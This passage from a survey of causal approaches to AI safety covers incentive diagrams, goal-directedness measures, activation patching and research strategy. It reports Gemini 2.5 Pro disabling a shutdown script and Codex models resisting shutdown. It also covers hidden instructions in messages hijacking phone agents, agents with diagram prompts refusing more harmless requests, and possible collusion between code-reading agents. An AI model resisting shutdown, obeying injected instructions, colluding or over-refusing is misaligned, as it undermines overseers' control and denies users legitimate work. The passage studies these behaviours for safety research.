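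Suppose 60% of the people who take painkillers in the training data are sick. An assistant that treated this correlation as causal would estimate the chance of sickness as 0.6q + (1 − q), which never falls below 0.6. It would therefore answer "sick" for every q and often be wrong.

Richens and Everitt also prove that if the agent always earns within δ of the optimum, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, though the reconstruction may miss weak causal links. They recovered causal models in this way from simulated agents in 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables.

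The theorem shows that the agent's decisions, across all the changes, contain the same information as the causal model, but not that a network stores a graph in any recognisable form. The proof assumes that the agent's decision does not affect its environment, which fits diagnosis but excludes most of the agents that worry safety researchers. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to drop this assumption, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, extends the result to agents robust "even under mediation". *General agents contain world models* (2025) similarly concludes that agents able to achieve many multi-step goals must have learned a model that predicts their environment.

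### Measuring how far a system pursues a goal

The four incentives describe optimal agents, and real systems are not optimal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, therefore use causal influence diagrams to measure how far a system behaves as if it were pursuing a given goal. They compare how well two hypotheses predict its choices: that it chooses at random, and that it pursues the goal with some level of competence β. For a single choice among k options,

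goal-directedness = max over β of E[log π_β(choice)] − log(1/k),

where π_β gives each option a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility).

In their example, a mouse can move towards a piece of cheese (utility 1) or away from it (utility −1). If it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting β is log 2, and the measure is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away, because its choices are just as predictable from the cheese's location.

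Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. A tennis player who wants to win may behave exactly like one who wants to win by a certain margin, so the score depends on which goals the analyst listed. Adding a second mouse creates another problem, because each mouse's best move may depend on what the other will do. A single-agent diagram leaves this out, and the game-theoretic alternatives soon take too much computation. The first objection is weaker against MacDermott and colleagues than it seems, because they follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that we may attribute a goal whenever doing so helps to predict behaviour. The second objection is harder to answer for AI systems that work in teams.

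Poor performance can also come from lack of ability rather than lack of effort. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by measuring a model's ability on each part of a task, then computing what it could achieve on the whole task by using that ability fully. In one task, a model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks, whose heights it can measure only with noise. If random towers average 15 cm and the model averages 16 cm when its measuring ability would allow 17 cm, its goal-directedness is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5.

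They tested eight models available in early 2025, and most scored below 1, often because the models measured the blocks fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. Later models are far more capable, so the scores are out of date, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a language model does whatever would earn it the most reward.

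*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combined behavioural tests with probes of an agent's activations. Changes to the environment that left the task equally difficult had little effect on the agent's behaviour, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals did affect it.

### Groups that behave like one agent

Single-agent diagrams can miss an incentive that belongs to a group of agents. A common reinforcement learning design combines an actor, which chooses actions, with a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor is trained to choose actions with high predictions, and the critic is trained to predict accurately. Under the graphical test, neither part has an instrumental control incentive on the state of the world, because the actor's score does not depend on the state and the critic cannot affect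 it. Yet the system as a whole acts to change the world in ways that bring reward.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) resolved this puzzle in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. If two actions bring rewards of 3 and 5, the critic learns to predict 3 and 5, and the actor chooses the second. If someone changes the rewards to 7 and 5, the critic learns the new values and the actor switches. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a simpler model, with one agent whose utility is the reward, correctly predicts how the actor and critic will respond to such changes. The simpler model shows both the path from the action through the state to the reward and the resulting incentive.

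They also tested when a group of people behaves like a single agent. In a simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on how much their countries would pollute. The researchers changed citizens' preferences and tried to predict the result by treating each country as one agent. They compared their errors with those from assuming that nothing would change:

| Voting rule | Change in prediction error |
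|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, which charges voters for the effect of their votes on others | 95.0% lower |
| Median vote | 88.6% lower |
| One citizen, chosen at random, decides | 9.3% higher |

Countries therefore behaved much like single agents under the first two rules but not under the third. The simulated citizens' utilities had the same mathematical form as those the researchers gave to countries, which probably made the first two results easier to obtain. Teams of AI agents may behave less like single agents than these countries did.

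### Agents that draw their own diagrams

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, gave the diagrams to the agents themselves. Before starting a task, a language model draws a causal influence diagram with its possible actions, the uncertain facts, and utilities for both helpfulness and safety. The program adds a text version of the diagram to the model's prompt, and the model can revise the diagram after each step. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, refusal rates on risky tasks were:

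| Test | Existing safety prompt | With diagrams | With diagrams never revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling a phone | 26% | 80% | 37% |
| Running code | 31% | 47% | 46% |
| Explicitly harmful requests | 74% | 87% | 85% |

Revision mattered most on the phone, where some dangers appear only during the task. In one case, the user asked the agent to follow a friend's suggestion, and the messages turned out to be about planning a theft. With the method, GPT-4o resisted malicious instructions hidden in messages and posts in 7 of 10 cases, up from 1. However, each action cost about three times as much, and the agents refused more of the harmless requests in the third test.

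These results do not depend on any of the theorems. The program checks that the diagram has no loops or disconnected parts, but nobody checks that its arrows are correct. The hidden instructions led two of the four models tested to add false nodes to their own diagrams. Hahm and colleagues did not compare the diagrams with a plain list of risks updated just as often, so the benefit may come from thinking about consequences at every step rather than from the causal structure.

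### What the diagrams leave out

Carey's thesis ends by discussing the method's weaknesses, the first of which is that someone has to know the graph. To give a recommender a path-specific objective, a developer needs to know either how the system models its effect on users or how users' preferences would develop without it. Everitt and colleagues reply that many of the arrows follow from design choices, since developers decide what an agent observes and what it earns reward for. This answers the objection well for the arrows around the agent, but less well for the arrow from posts to opinions, because developers don't choose how posts affect people's opinions.

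Another reply, from Richens and Everitt, is that if robust agents must have learned a causal model, developers could extract it from them. Carey doubts that this will help soon, because real systems adapt to some changes but not all, and any causal information they contain may be spread over millions of weights. Carey suggests testing whether leading systems have causal models, as researchers have done for networks that play chess and Othello.

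The second weakness is that the tests show only whether an incentive can exist, not how strong it would be. The recommender's graph would be the same whether changing a user's opinions gained it 20 clicks or a thousandth of a click. However, when a test rules out an incentive, the result holds whatever the sizes of the effects, even if nobody has measured them. The tests are therefore most useful for comparing designs, as when changing the reward removed a path from the recommender's graph. They are of little use for a system in which nearly everything affects everything else, because they can then rule out almost nothing.

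An incentive's strength can also be hard to measure. In the recommender example, the figure of 25 clicks assumes a user who reads the polarising feed but has the opinions that the balanced feed would have produced. No user can be in both situations, so experiments can't measure this number directly, and estimating it requires extra assumptions. Richens and Everitt's theorem recovers causal models that predict the effects of interventions, but these models aren't enough to answer questions that combine two incompatible situations. Carey recommends either making the assumptions explicit or redefining the incentives in terms that experiments can test.

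Optimality is a stronger assumption for a trained network than for Howard's clients, who hired an analyst to find the best choice. Benthall and Lujan extend the models to agents with limited memory and attention by counting the effort of thinking against the agent's utility. This covers an agent that falls short of its goal because it lacks resources, but not one that learned a different goal from the one in the diagram. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that an incentive that never enters an agent's decision problem doesn't affect what the agent does.

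Only experiments can show how often such mismatches occur, and Carey found few such experiments in 2024. Besides the toy recommender, the main example was work by Ward and colleagues, who devised a behavioural version of the instrumental control incentive and applied it to language models. Later studies of goal-directedness, collective agency and prompting test other uses of the framework. A direct test would train many recommenders on real or realistic users, giving some recommenders ordinary click rewards and others path-specific rewards. It would then measure how much each recommender changes its users' opinions and how many fewer clicks the safer design gets.

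## Causal mediation analysis as a tool for locating behaviour inside a network

In the recommender example, no experiment could directly measure how often users would click on a polarising feed while keeping their original opinions. The same kind of number is easy to obtain in a neural network, because a researcher can run the model on one input and force one component to act as it would on another. This helps researchers find the components responsible for a behaviour. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, give the example of a model that might refuse a request because it represents the request as toxic, or only because the request mentions a particular demographic group. A model that relies on toxicity itself would be much more likely to behave well on unfamiliar requests.

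This approach comes from causal mediation analysis, with the component as the intermediate variable, or mediator.

### Direct and indirect effects of a drug

In 1992 the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland defined direct and indirect effects by comparing what would happen to the same people under different conditions. Judea Pearl generalised the definitions in 2001. In Pearl's example, a drug gives some patients a headache, so they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Suppose the recovery rates are as follows:

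| Drug | Aspirin use | Patients who recover |
|---|---|---|
| No | As it would be without the drug | 40% |
| Yes | As it would be with the drug | 70% |
| Yes | As it would be without the drug | 60% |
| No | As it would be with the drug | 45% |

The total effect of the drug is 70 − 40 = 30 percentage points. The direct effect is what the drug achieves if each patient's aspirin use stays as it would have been without the drug, which is 60 − 40 = 20 points. The indirect effect, in Pearl's definition, is what the change in aspirin use achieves without the drug, which is 45 − 40 = 5 points. The direct and indirect effects add up to 25 points. Epidemiologists call the other 5 points the interaction, because they appear only when patients take both the drug and the extra aspirin.

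A randomised trial can measure only the first two rows. The other two describe patients who take the drug but use aspirin as if they had not, or the reverse. Randomly assigning aspirin as well would not solve the problem. Suppose half of all patients would take aspirin without the drug, and that, if given the drug, half of all patients would recover only with aspirin and the other half only without it. A trial that assigned both treatments would find that 50% of patients on the drug recover, with or without aspirin. But the recovery rate in the third row would be 100% if the patients who take aspirin without the drug are the ones it helps, and 0% if they are the ones it harms.

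Epidemiologists usually deal with this by assuming that a patient's aspirin use without the drug is unrelated to how that patient would respond to the drug combined with a given amount of aspirin. They call this cross-world independence. No data can test it, because no patient can both take the drug and go without it at the same time. Researchers must also assume that they have measured every common cause of aspirin use and recovery, such as how ill each patient was, and that the drug did not change any of those causes.

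### Activation patching

In a network, all four rows of the table are ordinary runs of the model, so a researcher can do without these assumptions. The usual procedure is called activation patching. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it works as follows:

1. Run the model on this clean prompt, save the output of every component, and record the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".
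2. Run the model on a corrupted prompt that lacks the relevant fact, for example one with three different names, so that no name is repeated. Save every component's output again.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, but replace one component's output with its saved output from the corrupted run. Everything after that component recomputes.
4. Record how far the difference in scores falls, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for each component.

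Researchers call this noising. In the reverse method, denoising, they put a component's clean output into the corrupted run and measure how much this restores the correct answer. Both methods need one extra run per component for each pair of prompts, so testing all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small takes 144 extra runs per pair.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

In 2020, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*. Given one of their prompts, "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% as the next word and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional increase in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

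To find one neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes for "man". For the direct effect, they put "man" in the prompt and held the neuron at its value for "nurse". Over 2,873 sentences about professions, the average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small but only 0.12 in a network of the same design with random weights, so the bias came from training.

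Vig et al. (2020) tested attention heads in GPT-2 using prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model could continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". Swapping 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as swapping all of them, and the first six that the search selected were in the middle layers. In a separate test on sentences about professions, about 4% of the neurons were enough to match the full effect, and most of these were in the word embeddings and the first layer. If a few components carry an unwanted behaviour, developers may be able to change it without retraining the whole model.

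An extended version of the study, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, compared the effects of single components with their joint effect. For attention heads, the sum of the separate indirect effects was within about 11% of the joint effect. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the sum was 4.0 and the joint effect was 112.3. Some of that gap comes from measuring effects as ratios. Two neurons that each double the ratio have separate effects of 1, but together they quadruple it, which is an effect of 3.

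For attention heads, the direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total effect. Vig and colleagues found this surprising because it is guaranteed in a linear model but not in a transformer. They showed that it requires no interaction between the component and the rest of the network, and that their data approximately met this condition.

### From single components to circuits

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a similar method, causal tracing, to look for where GPT models store facts. They added noise to the words that name the subject of a factual statement, then restored the original activations one at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer.

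Kevin Wang and colleagues looked for the whole circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete the sentence about Mary and John, a task known as indirect object identification (IOI). The circuit they found has 26 attention heads. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" appears twice. S-Inhibition heads use this information to make name mover heads attend less to "John", and the name movers copy "Mary" to the output. Negative name movers push the output towards the wrong name. The circuit also has backup name movers, some of which do little until the main ones are disabled. Wang and colleagues found the backups by disabling groups of heads, because patching heads one at a time would have missed some of them. They also used path patching, which sends a changed output only to chosen later components and leaves the rest of the network running as before.

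Researchers later automated the search for circuits, and most automated methods rank components or connections by the effect each has on its own. The IOI circuit became a standard reference for judging these methods, although finding it had required testing components in groups, which these methods usually don't do.

### The interaction hidden in a patching score

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that noising and denoising measure different quantities. Let a be the clean input and a′ the corrupted one. Write Y(a, M(a′)) for the output when the model runs on a but component M has its output from a′, and Y(a) for the output of an ordinary run on a. Then

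- pure indirect effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′), which denoising measures;
- natural indirect effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)), which noising measures;
- interaction = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′).

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the third, so noising measures the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. These names follow the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. Pearl called the pure indirect effect the "natural indirect effect", and Vig and colleagues followed him.

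In the drug example, the pure indirect effect is 5 points and the interaction is 5, so the natural indirect effect is 10. The two parts can also have opposite signs. The recommender gained 20 clicks from changing its users' opinions. If it had shown those users the balanced feed, their changed opinions would have reduced its clicks by 10, so the pure indirect effect was −10 and the interaction was 30.

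Two small logic circuits show why this matters for locating a behaviour. In both, the input A is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the component M copies A. The output depends on M and also directly on A.

| Output | Clean run | Clean run with M set to 0 | Corrupted run with M set to 1 | Corrupted run | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Natural indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
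| A AND M | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| A OR M | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In the AND circuit, noising attributes the entire effect to M. This overstates M's share, because cutting either M or the direct path changes the output from 1 to 0, so noising would attribute the entire effect to the direct path too. In the OR circuit, noising attributes none of the effect to M, because the direct path alone keeps the output at 1. Denoising makes the opposite errors, attributing none of the effect to M in the AND circuit and all of it in the OR circuit. The average of the two scores is ½ in both circuits, which is M's Shapley value in a game with M and the direct path as players.

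Every component of a transformer has a direct path around it, because the residual stream carries earlier information past it to later layers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the size of the interaction is at most the product of three numbers: how far changing the prompt moves the component's output, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and the greatest curvature of the final output between the four runs. If later layers only add up what they receive, the curvature is zero and so is the interaction. If the two prompts are nearly identical, both movements are small and the interaction is even smaller.

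### Effects on rankings

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several models by both measures and calculated the rank correlation between the two:

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between subject and verb | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, with the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year ("greater than") | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
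| IOI, with three different names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, with three different names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

As the bound suggests, agreement was best when the two prompts were most alike, as in the grammatical agreement task, which changes a single word from singular to plural. Similar prompts also explain why Vig and colleagues found so little interaction among attention heads, since their prompts for that test differed only in "he" or "she".

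A corrupted prompt that closely resembles the original is not always the better choice. Swapping the two names in the IOI task still leaves one name repeated, so heads that detect repetition behave similarly in both runs. Noising with that corruption ranks none of the circuit's four induction heads in the top 26, whereas using three different names ranks one of them second.

Noising and denoising each missed a different part of the IOI circuit. Noising underrated heads that do much the same job as others. One name mover had the largest pure indirect effect of any head, 2.58, but its interaction was −2.28, so noising scored it only 0.29 and ranked it twelfth. Four backup heads that behave like name movers ranked between 4th and 12th under denoising but between 15th and 128th under noising. Denoising underrated heads that help only if others are also working. It placed just one of the nine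 duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the top 26, where noising placed all nine, because the rest of the network was processing a prompt with no repeated name and could make little use of their signal.

A negative interaction does not show which other components duplicate a head's work. The four backup heads had negative interactions, which suggests that they compensate for the main name movers. But three of them had about the same effect whether or not Vaidyanathan and colleagues had disabled the name movers. A different backup head had almost no interaction in the single-head test, yet its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were disabled. Only group tests reveal such relationships, and 144 heads form 10,296 pairs even before larger groups are counted.

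Groups of components can also interact. Replacing the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with corrupted ones lowered the score difference by about 4.8, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. The heads outside the circuit support the right answer when the circuit is working and push towards the wrong one when it is not. This complicates faithfulness, the most common test of a circuit, which measures how much of a behaviour survives when researchers replace everything outside the circuit. The result includes every interaction among the replaced components, so researchers cannot predict it from the components' separate scores.

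Tests on artificial models can miss the problem. Researchers often evaluate circuit-finding methods on networks made with Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformer weights, because they know the circuits in these networks exactly. Of 129 such models, 99 had no measurable interaction in any component. Tracr stores each program variable in separate directions of the residual stream, so later steps seldom combine a component's output with anything else that the corruption changes. A method could therefore do well on these models and still misrank components in a trained one.

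Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction instead of trying to remove it. Researchers who already do noising can calculate it with one more run per component, since the other three outputs are known.

### Mechanisms that single patches cannot distinguish

Circuit researchers also reuse patching scores. If replacing a head's output changes the score by 0.5, they may assume the head would still contribute 0.5 after an earlier head changes. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) examines whether patching one component at a time can test this assumption.

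Suppose component A feeds component B, both output 0 on the clean prompt, and B copies A unless a researcher overrides it. Let a and b be their outputs. One hypothesis is that the final score is a + b, and another is that it is a + b + a(b − a). If the researcher sets only A to 1, B also becomes 1, and both hypotheses predict a score of 2. If the researcher sets only B to 1, both predict 1. Setting one component at a time cannot distinguish the hypotheses, because b equals a when only A is set and a is 0 when only B is set, so the extra term is always zero. If the researcher sets A to 1 and holds B at 0, the first hypothesis predicts 1 and the second predicts 0.

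Kadu and colleagues calculate how many hypotheses go undetected in this way. A cubic polynomial in two variables has 10 coefficients. When each component depends linearly on the one before, single patches test only points on two straight lines that meet at the clean values. A cubic has four coefficients along each line, and the two share their value at the meeting point, so the data determine only 7 numbers. The remaining 3 of 10, or 30%, are undetectable. With five components, the data determine 16 of 56 numbers, and the remaining 40, or 71.4%, are undetectable.

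These percentages apply to idealised linear connections. Through a normalisation step, single patches can miss only terms of degree 5 or more, and through a softmax they can't miss any polynomial term. In 185 experiments on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single patches always carried some information about every cubic term, but the evidence was often weak. In 171 of the experiments, the interaction predicted from the connection between the components was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when the researchers patched both components together as when they patched only one.

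They then tested the assumption directly on the IOI circuit. They set a name mover's output to a series of values, first with an S-Inhibition head at its clean output and then with that output replaced, and measured how much the name mover's effect on the score changed. In the median experiment, that effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. Some combinations changed it more, and the median experiment's largest change was 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts met both size limits the researchers had preregistered. They still call the result exploratory because a planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive. Most of the changes in those heads were too small to distinguish from numerical error by the margin they had set.

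Learning this required running the two extra combinations. Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic model to the single-patch data and used it to predict the changes, but its median error was 7.45 on the scale of the score difference, compared with an error of 0.01 from predicting no change.

The small change is consistent with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found in the same circuit, because the experiments changed different things. S-Inhibition heads work mainly by changing what the name movers attend to, and therefore what they write. Kadu and colleagues fixed what the name mover wrote, so they tested only how the rest of the network combines the two outputs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues let later heads respond, and found that disabling one S-Inhibition head halved the effects of both negative name movers. Much of the interaction in this circuit probably arises because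 heads change each other's outputs, while the final score is close to a sum of what they write. If so, a researcher can reuse a head's score after an upstream change only when that head's output stays the same.

### Replacement values and the topic of conversation

Patching scores also depend on what replaces a component's normal output. Researchers use its output on another prompt, zero, its average output over many prompts, or its normal output plus noise. Mueller and colleagues warn that researchers will identify different components depending on which replacement they use. The component may never output zero or its average on any real input, so later layers' responses to these values may reveal little about normal operation. In mediation analysis, replacing the output with zero also doesn't define an indirect effect, since no alternative input would have produced that value.

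A pair of prompts can differ in more ways than the researcher intended. If the toxic prompts in a dataset are mostly about politics and the harmless ones are about cooking, a component that recognises politics will seem responsible for toxicity. In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each MLP block in two small language models contributed to toxic responses, with and without an adjustment for topic. After the adjustment, the estimated contribution was spread over more blocks. A developer who ignored topic might therefore underestimate how many components they would need to edit to remove toxicity.

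The evidence is preliminary. The researchers sorted prompts into only three broad topics, whose rates of toxic responses were similar (6.6% to 8.7% in one model), and they did not check whether disabling the blocks they identified would reduce toxicity. They also estimated the effects statistically from normal runs of the models, without replacing any internal values, so they had to rely on the same assumptions as medical studies. They had to assume that no other common cause was missing and that any given activations could have come from many different questions. Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption may fail, because a question determines a network's activations exactly. Patching avoids the problem of missing common causes when each pair of prompts is on the same topic and differs in one relevant detail.

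### Causal abstraction and a shared benchmark

An indirect effect shows that a component matters to a behaviour, but not what the component computes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out a theory for testing claims about computation. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm, matches each of its variables to part of the network, and checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same result as changing the matching part of the network. Mediation analysis is the special case in which the algorithm has an input, one intermediate variable and an output.

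In one of their examples, a network receives four shapes and must answer "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The proposed algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. On the first input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". Replacing the second pair's result with the one from another input (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), where that pair matches, changes the algorithm's answer to "true". If the network implements this algorithm, copying the values of the neurons thought to store the second pair's result from the second input's run into the first's should also change the network's answer to "true".

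Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such exchanges on which the network and the algorithm agree. The researcher can exchange both intermediate results at once, using values from two different inputs, to test joint changes that single patches miss. Even a high score needs a baseline. If all shapes are equally likely, the second pair's result is the same in both inputs 5 times in 9. In those cases the exchange should leave the answer unchanged, so neurons that do nothing would score 56%.

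Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that agrees with the algorithm on every exchange. In a trained network, the algorithm's variables need not correspond to separate neurons, so distributed alignment search looks for combinations of neurons that match them. The test then applies more widely, but researchers also have more ways to find a match by chance. Earlier work has shown that patching such a combination can change a model's answer through a pathway that is normally inactive.

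Mueller and colleagues argue that the field still lacks common standards because most studies use their own tests. They propose judging an explanation by how few components it needs, how wide a range of inputs it covers, how well it avoids affecting other behaviours, and how faithfully it reproduces the model. Researchers often measure faithfulness but seldom check whether an explanation holds on unfamiliar inputs.

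The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods on the same four tasks and five models. One part scores methods for finding circuits. The best results came from methods that approximate patching with gradients and methods that learn which connections to keep. The other part scores methods for finding where a model represents a particular variable. Distributed alignment search did best, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons. Sparse autoencoders may still be useful when researchers don't know what to look for because, unlike distributed alignment search, they don't require researchers to specify the variable in advance.

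## Starting from a theory or starting from a safety problem

Researchers disagree about how to choose which methods to develop. Some start with an established theory and ask what it implies for AI systems. Others start with a safety problem and use whatever solves it, which often has little theory behind it.

### Steam engines

Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, uses the history of steam engines to argue for theory. In the early nineteenth century, engineers improved steam engines by trial and error, and found that higher pressures and temperatures made them more efficient. In 1817 a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A House of Commons committee recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves and pressure tests. Over the following decades, physicists developed thermodynamics and the kinetic theory of gases, which explained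 the patterns engineers had found.

Hoogland thinks AI is now at the stage steam power had reached in 1817. In this analogy, guardrails correspond to safety valves, and tests for dangerous capabilities correspond to pressure tests. Developers know that more data and computing power will improve a model's overall performance, but they can't reliably predict when a particular ability will appear or fail.

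The history also supports starting from a safety problem, because engineers had the committee's practical remedies decades before they had the physics. Hoogland does not show how much of the later improvement in safety came from thermodynamics and how much came from valves and better iron.

Hoogland's argument about data depends less on history. Most alignment techniques are ordinary training methods applied to different data. Next-token prediction gives a model its general abilities when the data is web text, and teaches it to follow instructions when the data is example conversations. Reinforcement learning improves its reasoning when applied to checkable answers, and is called RLHF when applied to human preferences. A theory of how data shapes a network would therefore apply to all of these techniques.

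### Systems that nobody has built yet

Another argument for theory is that evidence about present models may not apply to later ones. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, argues that tests can find failures but cannot rule out important kinds of failure. Its founders, who include cryptographers, want to define safety properties in advance and design mechanisms that provably have them. Resolution, a non-profit launched in 2026, similarly doubts that the experimental work at AI companies can justify confidence in a superintelligent system before anyone trains it.

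*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) applies the argument to the study of models' internals. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion. Gao compares much current safety work to fixing software by changing settings until it runs. The fix may stop working at any time, because nobody knows why it worked. Gao wants a full understanding of how networks compute, and lists singular learning theory as one of several ways to pursue it.

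### The invitation to mathematicians

Levine's *Math for AI Safety*, written in September 2026 to recruit mathematicians, sorts safety questions by the field that might answer them:

| Field | Main question | One of the open problems |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and game theory | When do AI agents cooperate? | How long must agents search for a proof before they cooperate? |
| Probability and causality | What are an agent's goals and beliefs? | How many experiments does it take to recover an agent's causal model from its behaviour? |
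| Algebra | What is a learned feature? | When does a sparse autoencoder find the true features, and when does it merge them? |
| Analysis and geometry | Which solution does training find? | Must the solutions with the smallest λ use an algorithm that people can read? |

The theorem in the first row concerns the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The program FairBot reads its opponent's source code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots appear to be stuck, since each must prove that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself.

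Löb's theorem shows that the two FairBots cooperate. It states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of S exists, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, and the system can prove this from the code of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove S, so both FairBots cooperate.

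Experiments with current chatbots would probably not have suggested this result. It matters for safety because agents that can read each other's code might also collude against the people they work for. The result is not yet practical, because FairBot searches through proofs of any length and a real program has to stop at some point. A version with a limit on proof length also cooperates with its copy if the limit is high enough, but how high it must be is an open problem.

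In the invitation, Levine asks for "civic" mathematicians, who choose problems by their likely benefit to people outside mathematics. Levine also warns that a correct proof can answer the wrong question. In Levine's example, a tool for proving inequalities produces a valid proof of a weaker statement than the user intended, because the tool's developers had not fully defined what it should do.

### Working backwards from the problem

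Carey's 2024 thesis develops the theory of incentives, but it ends by advising researchers to start from a concern, such as keeping control of an AI system, and to use incentive concepts only where they turn out to be relevant. For example, if developers want AI systems to explain their decisions, response incentives give a first analysis by identifying which observations would change an optimal agent's choice. Developers also need to know how strongly each observation affects the choice, which the graphical tests do not show, and whether the system can report its reasons at all, which has little to do with incentives.

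The thesis contains both kinds of research. Its chapter on shutdown starts from a safety problem. Another chapter starts from theory and works towards a complete graphical test for the value of information in tasks with several decisions, which Carey describes as "at least mildly relevant" to causal approaches to safety. Carey also counts it as a success of tool-building that Farquhar and colleagues used the concept of an instrumental control incentive to see that several safety problems, which researchers had treated separately, had the same structure.

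Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) goes further than Carey. The company's interpretability team had hoped to reverse-engineer entire networks and was disappointed by how little progress the field had made. The team now asks researchers to choose a goal that matters for safety, find a task on today's models that tracks progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first.

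The team's experience with sparse autoencoders explains much of the change. The team spent much of 2024 improving them, and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations from a few features. Reconstruction improved, but nobody could say how small the error had to be for the features to be useful. The team learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built on these features would generalize better to unfamiliar data. The prediction was mostly wrong, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

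The main worry about starting from a method is that researchers will improve what they can measure with it. Starting from a borrowed theory carries the same risk. For example, someone who starts from Carey's graphical tests will ask whether an incentive can exist, although the incentive's strength may matter more.

Google DeepMind also sets a higher standard for projects on toy models or very small language models such as GPT-2 small, because these models' quirks may not appear in larger systems. Much of the evidence about activation patching and the local learning coefficient comes from such models. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues likewise want to judge interpretability research by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field.

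In one of its own investigations, the team used simple methods to explain why a model interfered with its shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. An influence diagram of the task would have allowed for an incentive to prevent shutdown, since an agent that is switched off can't finish its work. But the diagram could not have shown whether that incentive or the confusion caused the behavior.

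However, the explanation may not apply to other models. The research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification.

### How each side answers the other

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that nobody can tell in advance what the most important discoveries will be good for. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. These examples are selective because they leave out the curiosity-driven research that led nowhere. But the team accepts that undirected science may produce more of the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. They argue only that the field already does more of it than it needs, because researchers enjoy it.

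The team admits that practical tasks can also mislead researchers. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark yet miss every carefully planned deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep checking whether progress on a task is still progress toward the goal behind it.

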